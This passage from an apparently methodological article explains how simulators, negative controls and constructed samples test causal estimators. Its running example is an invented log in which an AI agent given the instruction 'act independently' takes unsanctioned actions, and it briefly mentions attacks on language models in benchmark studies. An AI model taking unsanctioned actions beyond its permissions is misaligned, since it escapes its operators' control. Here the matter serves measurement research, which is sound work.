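The estimate is therefore 0.21 on average. The formula also gives the direction of the bias. If the teams had mostly added the instruction to easy tasks, the difference in U would be −0.8 and the average estimate would be −0.11, so an instruction that causes misbehaviour would seem to prevent it. Assigning the instruction by coin flip removes the bias because it makes the difference in U zero on average, however strongly difficulty affects the outcome.

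With 1,000 transcripts in each group, the standard error is

√(0.28 × 0.72/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,000) ≈ 0.016

and the 95% interval extends about 0.032 on either side of the estimate. To contain 0.05, the interval would need an estimate almost eight standard errors below the average. A researcher could generate a billion datasets without seeing one.

### Adjusting for an imperfect label

An analyst who suspects that difficulty matters might ask a language model to rate each task as hard or easy, then fit a linear regression of Y on the instruction and the rating. If the rating is right 80% of the time, regardless of the prompt and the outcome, this adjustment may still leave much of the bias.

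Among the tasks with the instruction, the model rates 720 of the 900 hard ones as hard and wrongly rates 20 of the 100 easy ones as hard, for a total of 740. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Truly hard tasks, by rating | With "act independently" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated hard | 720 of 740 (97.3%) | 80 of 260 (30.8%) | 66.5 points |
| Rated easy | 180 of 260 (69.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 66.5 points |

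Among tasks with the same rating, the two groups still differ greatly in their share of hard tasks, and the omitted-variable formula applies to this remaining difference. The bias is 0.20 × 0.665 = 0.133 in both rows, so the regression estimate averages 0.05 + 0.133 ≈ 0.18. Adjusting for a rating that is right four times out of five removes only a sixth of the bias.

The adjustment does so little because the instruction and difficulty are strongly correlated. Among tasks that have the instruction and are rated "easy", more than two-thirds are really hard. More accurate ratings help slowly at first, with the average estimate falling from 0.148 at 90% accuracy to 0.113 at 95% and 0.066 at 99%. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassified confounding variable* (2019), which derives similar formulas for medical treatments, finds that the bias is greatest when the label is equally likely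 to be positive whether or not a case has the feature, since the label then carries no information about the feature.

The table below compares the three analyses of the same simulator, using normal approximations. The false-positive rate comes from a version of the simulator without the 0.05T term in the behaviour rule.

| 2,000 transcripts, true effect 0.05 | Average estimate | RMSE | Coverage | False-positive rate | Power |
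|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.21 | 0.161 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjusted for the 80% rating | 0.18 | 0.134 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjusted for true difficulty | 0.05 | 0.028 | 95% | 5% | 44% |

The two biased analyses always report an effect, even when there is none, so their high power is no advantage. The sound analysis misses the effect more than half the time and would need about 4,800 transcripts to detect it 80% of the time. An analyst who tried all three on the real log and preferred a statistically significant result would probably discard the sound analysis.

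Small biases are harder to notice. With the 99% accurate rating, the bias is 0.016 and the coverage with 2,000 transcripts is about 91%, which might look like a minor flaw. Coverage falls to about 51% with 20,000 transcripts and to practically zero with 200,000, because the intervals shrink around the wrong value. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend simulating several sizes of dataset. They also suggest counting how often the intervals contain the estimator's own average, rather than how often they contain the true effect. If they contain that average 95% of the time, the intervals have the right width and the poor coverage comes from bias.

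### Planting one fault at a time

A researcher can use the simulator to learn what different faults look like, preferably by planting them one at a time, since two faults may cancel each other out. The hidden confounder above causes a bias that more data does not remove, but that disappears once the program assigns the instruction by coin flip.

A regression with the wrong functional form can be biased even when it includes every confounder. Suppose the instruction raises the rate of unsanctioned actions by 10 points on hard tasks and has no effect on easy ones, so the average effect is still 5 points. The teams now add it to half of the hard tasks and a tenth of the easy ones. A linear regression with terms for the instruction and difficulty, but not their interaction, gives an estimate of 7.4 points on average. It weights the effect on each kind of task by the share of those tasks with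 the instruction times the share without it. The weights are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for hard tasks and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for easy ones, which gives 10 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 7.4. The estimate moves when the researcher changes only the assignment rule, which is a sign of bias. An interaction term fixes the problem, provided the analyst then averages the two effects over all tasks.

*Clustered prompts* leave the estimate right on average but make the interval too narrow. For example, the 2,000 transcripts might come from 100 prompts, with 20 transcripts each, and a coin flip might decide whether all the transcripts from a prompt get the instruction. If outcomes from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the formula for independent transcripts gives. The nominal 95% intervals then contain the true effect only about 75% of the time,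 and the false-positive rate is about 25% instead of 5%.

*Judge error that differs by group* resembles confounding, but random assignment doesn't remove it. In a simulator with random assignment, the true rates of the behaviour are 20% with the instruction and 15% without. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the transcripts that have the instruction but not the behaviour, and makes no other errors, the recorded rates are 24% and 15%. The estimated effect is then 9 points instead of 5, and the analysis would still find an effect of about 4 points if the instruction did nothing. The researcher can confirm the cause by replacing the judge's labels with the simulator's record of the true behaviour, which removes the bias.

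A labelling rule should have realistic error rates. In an epidemiological case study, *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) drew each recorded outcome from a logistic regression on the true outcome and the observed confounders. It took the strength of the link between true and recorded outcomes from published research and had experts confirm it. For a language-model judge, a hand-checked sample of transcripts from each group could supply the error rates.

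*Selection on the outcome* occurs when the behaviour affects which transcripts are kept. Say the company keeps every transcript with an unsanctioned action and deletes half of the harmless ones to save space. Among the remaining transcripts, the rates of unsanctioned action are 33.3% with the instruction and 26.1% without, a gap of 7.2 points. The odds ratio is still 1.42, because the deletion halves the number of harmless transcripts in both groups. An instruction with no effect would still appear to have none. But if the company deletes half of the harmless transcripts only in the group with the instruction, the odds ratio doubles to 2.8.

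### Parameter recovery

When an analysis estimates many numbers at once, as the regression in *Propensity Inference* does, researchers often test *parameter recovery*. They choose a value for every parameter, generate data from the model's own equation, fit the model to those data and check whether the estimates match the chosen values.

*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of how travellers adapt to experience, tested whether its model could recover known parameters from 100 synthetic datasets built to mirror its real data. Failure would have revealed either a coding error or parameters that the data could not distinguish. The paper says that successful recovery also supports the model's assumptions about how real people think. This overstates what recovery shows, because the synthetic travellers were programmed to follow those assumptions.

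Recovering the true values in one simulated dataset is even weaker evidence. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) generated a single dataset and found that 38 of 41 nominal 90% intervals contained the true value, close to the expected 37. The paper rightly does not call this an estimate of coverage. All 41 intervals depend on the same random draw, so their errors may be correlated, and measuring coverage would require many datasets generated with the same true values.

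High coverage can also accompany very poor estimates. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which estimates the preferences of AI models from a game about Greenland's sovereignty, simulated 100 sets of five parameters with 40 observations for each set. The 95% intervals contained the true value every time, which the paper takes as a sign of good calibration. But well-calibrated intervals would miss about 5% of the time, so these were probably too wide. The average size of the bias was between 56% and 106% of a parameter's whole range, against a target of 10%. The paper therefore relies only on the signs of the parameters and the order of the models. That is more cautious, but errors this large could also put models in the wrong order unless they affect all models alike.

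### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian analyses have a check of their own. A Bayesian analysis combines its prior with the data to produce a posterior, the range of values that remains plausible afterwards. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a way to test whether the software computes posteriors correctly:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
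2. Generate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the analysis and take L random draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below the true value. This count, from 0 to L, is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is right, the true value and the posterior draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the draws. With 99 draws per dataset and 1,000 datasets, each bar of a 20-bar histogram should contain about 50 ranks, and 99% of bars should contain between roughly 32 and 68.

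The shape of the histogram indicates what went wrong. According to *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025), a hump in the middle means that the analysis overstates its uncertainty, while a U shape means that the true value falls too often near the edge of the posterior draws or outside them, so the analysis understates its uncertainty. If most ranks are low, few posterior draws fall below the true value and the estimates are too high.

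This check would suit *Propensity Inference*, where different sampling chains sometimes gave different answers. But it would not show whether the estimates are good. An analysis that returned the prior whatever the data would still pass, because the true values are also drawn from the prior. Something close to this happens when a model has no recorded misbehaviour in an environment.

Good calibration on average can also hide poor results for large effects. Take the prior from *Propensity Inference*, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the logarithm of the odds ratio, and suppose the data give an estimate with a standard error of 1. The posterior is centred halfway between zero and that estimate. If the prompt has no effect, the 95% intervals contain the truth in 99% of datasets. If the true odds ratio is 7.4, the typical posterior estimate is 2.7 and the intervals contain the truth in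 only 78%. Simulation-based calibration would not detect this problem, because it averages over all the effects the prior allows and large ones are rare. A safety researcher who worries mainly about large effects should also fix the effect at a large value and measure coverage there.

### Intervals around benchmark scores

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to test the usual confidence interval around a benchmark score. Its formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. They drew 100 true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 datasets. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Two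 alternatives, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval, performed well even with few questions.

The 92.5% figure averages over all accuracies, which Morris and colleagues advise against, and it understates the problem for rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, 37% of samples of 100 answers will contain no misbehaviour. For those samples the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage is only about 63%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest at least 20 to 30 data points per group as a rule of thumb for conventional methods such as t-tests, but at a 1% rate about three-quarters of groups of 30 would contain no misbehaviour.

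Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and gave each cluster its own success rate. The standard correction for clustering did not produce correct coverage in small datasets.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025; accepted for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, address the same problem when the clusters are unlabelled. Their model groups prompts with similar meanings, assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed for all prompts in a group, and weights all groups equally. They applied it to four sets of attacks on two small language models and estimated that treating all prompts as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

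They checked how well the model predicted held-out results, where its average error was 4–73% lower than that of simpler methods, and compared its groups with groups that people had made. Neither check used data with a known answer or measured how often the model's intervals contain the true value, and some of the intervals look too narrow. For an attack that prompts Pythia to repeat a word forever, the estimated success rate on the same data was 64–69% with one method of measuring similarity and 70–76% with another. The two methods group the prompts differently, and neither interval accounts for the choice of method. The intervals also don't account for which groups the benchmark happens to contain, because the model averages only over those present. A simulator could draw groups at random from a larger population with known success rates and count how often the intervals contain the population's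 average.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measured coverage with known parameters. It simulated 100 or 200 families of language models, each with one to eight members, and repeated this 200 times, which gives a simulation error of about 1.5 percentage points for 95% coverage. Even the smaller simulation has 100 families, while Liu, Bertsch and colleagues collected only 92 individual models for their regression. Anyone applying the framework to a database of that size would need to rerun the simulation with fewer families.

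### A planted acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simulator to test whether they could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The researchers, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first put models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

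The researchers simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and faster after it. Benchmark difficulty rose steadily throughout. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores within certain bounds, such as 5% to 95%. Using only these scores, not the underlying capabilities, they estimated capability over time and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration if the second slope was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

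With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. When the researchers generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If an acceleration was as likely as not beforehand and the method never missed a real one, a report of an acceleration would be correct about 72% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a report as a reason to investigate further.

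On the real scores, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold threshold. The false-positive rate makes this weak evidence on its own, but a separate analysis of the length of tasks AI systems can complete also suggested a speed-up in 2024, of about 1.75-fold.

The same simulator could also reduce the false alarms. Ho and colleagues could simulate many histories without an acceleration, find the ratio of slopes that only 5% of them exceed, and use that ratio as the threshold. They could then add accelerations again and measure how much longer the stricter test takes to detect them.

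## When does a simulator give false reassurance?

In the simulated company log, a regression that adjusted for each task's true difficulty had no bias and 95% coverage. This result was guaranteed because the behaviour rule and the regression both added the effects of the instruction and of difficulty. The same regression was biased when the instruction mattered only on hard tasks, but a researcher who had simulated only the additive rule would have missed this bias.

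### The inverse crime

Researchers who work on inverse problems call this kind of test an *inverse crime*. An inverse problem means working backwards from measurements to their causes, such as from voltages on the body's surface to the conductivity of the tissue inside. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines the term as using the same theory, or very nearly the same, both to generate test data and to interpret them. The work that coined the phrase warned researchers to generate test data with a program that has "no connection" to the one under test.

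*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers this kind of electrical imaging, recommends an independent model of the physics. It says researchers should at least divide the simulated body into a much finer grid than the reconstruction program uses, and not make that grid by subdividing the program's own. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trained an imaging method on simulated wave measurements and tested it on measurements simulated with less accurate numerical approximations. This is a mild test because it changes only the accuracy of the calculation, so it would miss any error in the shared theory.

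Wirgin questions whether researchers must always avoid the "inverse crime" of using the same model to simulate data and to analyse it. There is a good case for doing so as a first check. Researchers do this deliberately in parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration, which can expose programming errors but can't show whether the equation fits the world badly. In *Propensity Inference*, the 12-factor regression often captured well under half of the predictable variation in behaviour, so a simulator built from the same regression would often omit most of that variation.

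### Fitting the simulator to the data at hand

*Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) tested whether simulators whose rules come from the data that the researcher wants to analyse can pick the best estimator for that data. It examined two designs.

The *placebo* design uses only cases that did not receive the intervention. The researcher fits a model to the full data that predicts the intervention from each case's characteristics, then uses it to assign a pretend intervention to some of the untreated cases. The true effect is zero, so the best estimator is the one whose estimate is closest to zero. The *structured* design fits a probability distribution to each variable, given the variables before it, and draws new cases from these distributions. The fitted equations determine the true effect.

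In theory, either design is guaranteed to pick the better of two estimators only if it reproduces their biases and ranks their variances correctly. The placebo design can easily fail to do this. If job training changes how earnings depend on education, for example, a simulation made up of untrained people omits that change and any bias it would cause. Advani and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, in which an ordinary regression was biased and a more flexible estimator was not. The placebo design picked the better estimator in 2.3% of samples and the structured design in 0.2%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

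They then turned to the job-training experiment that LaLonde had used. They treated 185 trainees and 7,660 people from a national survey as a complete population and drew 1,000 samples from it, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 others. Because the experiment gave an effect of $1,794, they could calculate the actual bias of seven estimators. They ran both designs on every sample and recorded which estimator each design selected. For comparison, they also chose estimators at random and with a bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample itself and needs no model.

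| How the estimator was chosen | Average absolute bias of the chosen estimator | Mean squared error above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo simulation | about $500 | 18% |
| Structured simulation | about $600 | 16% |
| Bootstrap | about $180 | 8% |
| At random | about $200 | 142% |

The least biased estimator was off by only $16, but both designs selected much more biased ones. On average, their rankings of the estimators by bias were negatively correlated with the true ranking (−0.21 for the placebo design and −0.37 for the structured one). They did better on mean squared error, which also includes variance, because they reproduced the variance well and it made up most of the error in samples of this size. In a log with hundreds of thousands of transcripts, the variance would be small and most of the error would be bias, so the designs would be least helpful for the largest logs.

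The $1,794 estimate is uncertain, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with the experiment's control group, who had received no training, in place of the trainees. The true effect was therefore exactly zero, but both designs still did worse than random choice on bias. In a third version, built to have no hidden confounding, they did no better than random choice on bias, although the structured design beat the bootstrap on mean squared error. These results come from one training programme and seven estimators. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to apply several estimators and check how much the results differ.

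If the log in the invented example had no record of difficulty, both designs would leave out this confounder and give the company false reassurance. A structured simulator fitted to the log would reproduce the 21-point gap as the true effect, so the raw comparison would recover it and appear unbiased. In the placebo design, no recorded feature would predict the instruction, so the researcher would assign the pretend instruction to transcripts at random, and the raw comparison would correctly find no effect.

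### Benchmarks that favour some methods

Machine-learning researchers often test estimators on *semi-synthetic* data, which combine real cases with simulated outcomes. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, examined the most popular benchmark of this kind. It uses records of 747 premature infants from a trial of specialist child care. To imitate an observational study, its creator removed the treated children with non-white mothers, then generated outcomes with two equations:

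expected outcome without care = exp((x + A)β)

expected outcome with care = xβ − ω

Here x is a child's characteristics, β is a set of random weights, A is a fixed offset, and ω is a constant chosen so that the average effect on treated children is 4. The task is to estimate how the effect varies from child to child.

Published results on this benchmark gave an average error of 0.88 for TARNet, a neural network, and 3.8 for causal forests, a method based on decision trees. Curth and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the exponential curve, which rises steeply for a few children. Trees predict by averaging similar cases, so they cannot follow the curve beyond the cases they have seen. Another reason was that causal forests estimate the effect directly, while TARNet estimates the two outcomes and subtracts. Estimating the effect directly helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes,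 but here the effect was the difference between a curve and a line, so it was not simpler.

The researchers then added the exponential curve to the outcome infants would have with care as well, leaving the infants and the estimators unchanged. This made the effect a straight line, and causal forests did best throughout.

Averaging also exaggerated the original gap. In a set of 100 of the benchmark's simulated datasets, the standard deviation of the effect across children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51, and the few extreme datasets dominated the average error. These were also the least realistic, since they implied that the care badly harmed some children, which does not fit the original trial's results. In the less extreme datasets, tree-based methods did better than neural networks.

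Another benchmark, from a 2016 competition, has the opposite bias and favours tree-based methods. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, found that the benchmark's program converts 27 counts into yes-or-no variables before generating outcomes. Decision trees split cases in the same way. With the converted variables as inputs, a neural network improved substantially, while the tree-based method did no better than before.

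Anyone who compares estimators for model behaviour on a single simulator faces the same problem, because the simulator's behaviour rule favours some estimators over others. For example, a logistic rule favours logistic regression, while a rule that makes the model misbehave only when three conditions hold at once favours trees. Curth and colleagues still recommend using simulation to find out why methods perform differently, because a researcher can vary one feature of the simulation at a time. They suggest varying it from the setting that suits a new method best to the one that suits it least.

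Keeping some real outcomes makes semi-synthetic data more realistic. In one design that Curth and colleagues discuss, the researcher starts with the real outcomes of untreated cases and adds only a simulated effect. The company could take its 1,000 transcripts without the instruction, assign "act independently" to some of them by an invented rule, and relabel enough harmless ones as unsanctioned to raise the rate by 5 points. That means relabelling one harmless transcript in 19 on easy tasks and one in 15 on hard ones. The baseline behaviour would then depend on the tasks in the same complicated ways as in the real data. But the effect would still be invented, and its form could suit one estimator better than another.

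### Generators that learn from data

A *learned generator* replaces the handwritten rules with a model trained on real data. Credence, which Parikh and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a generator to imitate a dataset while fixing the effect at a value the researcher chooses. This avoids simulated outcomes that look nothing like the real ones. Curth and colleagues expect such benchmarks to favour the estimators most similar to the generator, so data generated by a neural network would tend to favour estimators that use neural networks.

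A close fit to the data also cannot show which effect is right. Without a record of difficulty, the company's log is equally consistent with a 21-point effect and no confounding, a 5-point effect and 16 points of confounding, or no effect and 21 points of confounding. A generator built on any of these assumptions could match the log perfectly, but the bias in the raw comparison would be 0, 16 or 21 points, depending on which one the researcher had chosen.

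Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use a language model to supply the rules and call the result a *sequence-driven structural causal model*. The researcher draws a causal graph and lists possible sentences for each variable. In a toy example, the variables include the weather ("The weather outside is cold"), whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside, and whether their marathon time then improves or worsens.

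To generate a case, a program works through the variables in causal order. For each variable, it gives the language model only the sentences already chosen for that variable's direct causes and gets the model's probability for each sentence on the list. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to draw a sentence at random. The researcher therefore decides which variables can influence which, and the model's probabilities determine how strong those influences are.

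The program can also produce the outcome that would have followed a different choice. It keeps the background variables, such as the runner's name, and everything else the intervention cannot affect. It changes "to the gym" to "for a run outside" and generates the later variables again. This requires a record of all the background variables, which the program has because it created them. In their main tests, Bynum and Cho used the logarithm of an outcome's probability rather than a randomly drawn outcome, so a case's two potential outcomes did not differ merely because of random sampling.

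Their benchmark has 14 variables about breast cancer. The intervention is the tumour's level of the protein PD-L1, and the outcome is the choice of therapy. Because language models are sensitive to wording, the researchers prepared ten phrasings of each variable and used 50 random combinations of them. For each combination, they generated 20 datasets with GPT-2 and 20 with Llama-3-8b, or 1,000 per model.

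When all the variables were visible, methods designed for causal questions recovered the average effect clearly better than methods that ignored confounding. Estimating how the effect varied between patients was harder. BART, which adds up many small decision trees, explained the most variation and was the only method for this task whose 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. Methods that combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the intervention sometimes explained as much variation but did much worse on average, and neural networks were unstable with their default settings. When Bynum and Cho hid age, medical conditions, medication and menopausal status, no method estimated the variation well.

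Nobody wrote these rules by hand, so they are less likely to have the form that a particular estimator assumes. But the researcher cannot directly set how much confounding they contain, and the effects are not facts about medicine. For example, a higher PD-L1 level made no difference on average to the probability of one therapy plan in the GPT-2 data, but always raised it in the Llama data.

In research on prompts, the language model's own behaviour is the subject, so the model does not have to imitate anything else. The company could run its agent on real tasks with and without the instruction, and simulate only the teams' decisions about when to use it.

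### Discarding part of an experiment

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, describe how to test an estimator with data from any randomised experiment. The researcher selectively discards cases to leave a confounded sample, called a *constructed observational sample*, and checks whether the estimator can recover the experiment's result from it. The cases and outcomes are real, and only the selection is artificial. Gentzel and colleagues tested seven methods on 37 datasets, some from randomised trials and others from simulators, real computer systems or observational data with artificial outcomes. Performance differed notably between these sources, so a method's record on simulators alone may be a poor guide to how it performs on other data.

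Suppose the company ran an experiment with 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and randomly assigned the instruction to half of each. To recreate its teams' habits, a researcher keeps all the easy tasks without the instruction and all the hard ones with it, but only a random one in nine of the others. If we ignore random variation, the results are as follows.

| Invented data: unsanctioned actions | Full experiment | After discarding |
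|---|---|---|
| Easy, without the instruction | 25 of 500 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Easy, with it | 50 of 500 (10%) | about 6 of 56 (10%) |
| Hard, without it | 125 of 500 (25%) | about 14 of 56 (25%) |
| Hard, with it | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All, without it | 15% | 7% |
| All, with it | 20% | 28% |
| Raw gap | 5 points | 21 points |

The true effect is still 5 points, but the raw gap is now 21, as in the company's log. An estimator passes if its estimate is about 5. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty gives that result on average. In any one sample, its standard error is about 3.7 points, mostly because of the two groups of 56, so the researcher should repeat the discarding many times with new random choices.

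The share to keep comes from a rule that Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, proposed. Let C be the recorded feature that will become the confounder, P(T) the probability of a case's actual assignment T in the experiment, and P\*(T | C) the probability that the researcher wants that assignment to have. Then

probability of keeping a case = P\*(T | C) / (M × P(T)),

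where M is the largest value of P\*(T | C) / P(T), so that no probability exceeds 1. In the example, P(T) is 0.5 and P\*(T | C) is 0.9 for the combinations the teams favour and 0.1 for the others. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, M is 1.8, and the probabilities of keeping a case are 1 and 1/9.

This rule preserves the mix of tasks. The probability of keeping a task, averaged over its possible assignments, is

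Σ P(T) × P\*(T | C) / (M × P(T)) = (1/M) × Σ P\*(T | C) = 1/M,

which is 56% for both easy and hard tasks. The average effect in the remaining sample is therefore the same as in the experiment, apart from chance.

Gentzel and colleagues' procedure preserves the mix of easy and hard tasks only when half of the cases in the experiment received the intervention. It draws a new assignment for each case, with probabilities that depend on C, and keeps the case if the new assignment matches the actual one. If only 30% of the company's tasks had received the instruction, the procedure would keep 66% of the easy tasks and 34% of the hard ones. Suppose the instruction adds 10 points on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones. The average effect is 5 points in the experiment but 3.4 in the remaining sample. An estimator that adjusted perfectly would seem to be biased by −1.6 points, because the test compares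 its estimate from the remaining sample with the average effect in the full experiment.

Keith and colleagues demonstrated the problem in artificial experiments, using an estimator that had the right confounders and the right equation. When 30% of cases were treated and the true effect was 2.5, the older procedure made this estimator look biased by 0.22, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true effect. With the new rule, the apparent bias was 0.009, and 97% of the intervals contained the true effect. Both procedures worked when half of the cases were treated.

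### Confounding that appears only in text

Keith and colleagues also applied their rule to a real experiment on an academic search engine. The site had randomized whether the PDF button or the "enhanced reader" button came first on a paper's page, and recorded whether the visitor clicked the enhanced reader. Putting the enhanced reader first raised its click rate by 9.6 points on pages about physics or medicine. The researchers discarded some visits so that button order depended on the paper's field, then hid the field from the estimators, which could see only the words of the title and abstract. A classifier can identify the field from those words almost perfectly.

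This closely resembles a log of prompts that includes each task's text but no label for its difficulty. Making no adjustment gave an average error of 21% of the true effect. Adjusting for the hidden field, which is the correct adjustment, still left an error of 12% because the samples were small. The best text-based estimator, which used decision trees and combined a model of the clicks with a model of the button order, did about as well.

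Some adjustments made the estimates worse. One method, double machine learning, had an average error of 13% with decision trees but 191% with linear models. The two kinds of model predicted held-out data almost equally well, so a researcher who chose between them by predictive accuracy could have ended up with an error nine times as large as with no adjustment.

Even this experiment had little data for some comparisons. Only 34 of its 4,379 visits involved both the rarer field and a click. Keith and colleagues advise researchers to check, before testing any estimator, that discarding data creates more bias than remains by chance after the correct adjustment.

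Such experiments are practical for prompts, but few collections of randomised or systematically varied training runs exist. DataDecide could support a small test because it includes every data recipe at every model size. A researcher could keep mostly large models for some recipes and mostly small ones for others, then check whether a regression still recovers the known differences between recipes. This would test how well the regression handles confounding by model size, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

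### Confounders nobody recorded

A constructed sample can contain only confounding that the researcher created from a recorded feature. The researcher can then hide that feature, as Keith and colleagues did, and measure the resulting bias. If the company's analysts could see neither the difficulty nor the text of the tasks, the constructed sample would show a bias of 16 points. But the researcher chose the strength of that confounder, so the result does not show how strong the hidden confounders are in the real log.

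The company's teams may also add "act independently" after an earlier attempt at the task has failed, without anyone recording the failure. If the agent is more likely to break rules on those tasks, the log is confounded by something that can't be detected from the difficulty label or the text. The researcher cannot recreate this confounding by discarding cases, because the experiment has no record of failed attempts either. An estimator that adjusts for difficulty could therefore pass every test on constructed samples and still have a large error on the log.

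Finding such a confounder takes knowledge of how the teams work, so someone would have to ask them why they added the instruction. Hernán, whose textbook supplied the example of Zeus's relatives, has objected to competitions between estimators on similar grounds. Keith and colleagues report that he compared one to evaluating "spherical cows in a vacuum" because it discounted the need for subject-matter expertise.

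## What can be checked when the true effect is unknown?

An analyst who has only the company's log cannot compare an estimate with the true effect. But a hidden confounder, such as an earlier failed attempt at the task, usually affects other things besides the behaviour being studied, and the analyst can look for those effects. The analyst can also calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. These checks can show that an estimate is wrong or fragile, but they cannot prove that it is right.

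### Outcomes the intervention cannot affect

A *negative-control outcome* is something the intervention cannot have changed. If an analysis finds an effect on it, something is wrong with the analysis or the data. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guide for epidemiologists, gives two conditions for a valid one: the intervention must not cause it, and it must have the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest.

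Suppose nobody recorded difficulty in the company's log, but 40% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones arrive with attached files. The files were there before the agent started, so the instruction to "act independently" cannot have affected them. Yet 37% of the tasks with the instruction have attachments, compared with 13% of those without. The analyst can infer from this 24-point gap that the two groups of tasks differed from the start.

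If the analyst had used the day of the month instead, there would have been no gap, because difficulty is unrelated to the date. The 21-point estimate would have passed the test and still been wrong. A control can also raise a false alarm. If teams add the instruction because a task has attachments, but attachments don't affect rule-breaking, the control will show a gap that is not evidence of bias in the estimate of interest. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's caveats, adds that two opposing biases can cancel out in the control and hide the confounding.

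Subtracting the gap in the control from the estimate removes the bias only if the confounder affects the control exactly as much as it affects the behaviour. Here, difficulty raises the rate of attachments by 30 points but the rate of unsanctioned actions by only 20, so subtraction gives 21 − 24 = −3 points, when the true effect is 5.

Another approach is to estimate the typical size of the bias from many negative controls. The company could estimate the effects of 40 other lines in its system prompts that should not affect rule-breaking, such as a line about date formats. Suppose those estimates average 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5 after allowing for sampling error. The 21-point gap is about 13 standard errors from zero by the usual calculation, but only about 2.5 standard deviations from the average bias. Bots and colleagues explain that the method assumes the bias follows a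 normal distribution. It also assumes that the bias for "act independently" is of the same kind as the bias for the other lines, which is doubtful if teams choose date formats without thinking about difficulty.

Negative controls can also show that a judge treats the two groups differently. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, which deals with medical studies, explains that a control used this way must be subject to the same influences on detection as the real outcome. For a language-model judge, the analyst could ask the judge whether the agent deleted a file in tasks where it had no access to files, so that every positive label would be an error. If the judge reported deletions in 10% of transcripts with the instruction and 5% of those without, its false-positive rate would depend on the prompt.

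Good controls are harder to find for training, because a training choice can affect everything a model does. One possible control is the scores of a developer's earlier models, since using more code in 2024 cannot have improved models released in 2022. If the developers that used more code in 2024 already had better models in 2022, a regression estimate that code raises scores is suspect, unless those developers were already using more code in 2022.

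### Placebo prompts

An analyst who can edit a prompt and rerun the model avoids confounding by users, but any edit that changes the meaning also changes the wording, and models often respond to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

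The paraphrase serves as a placebo, and its effect can depend on how much of the text it changes. The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers to one question when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore had a language model write paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the edit under test.

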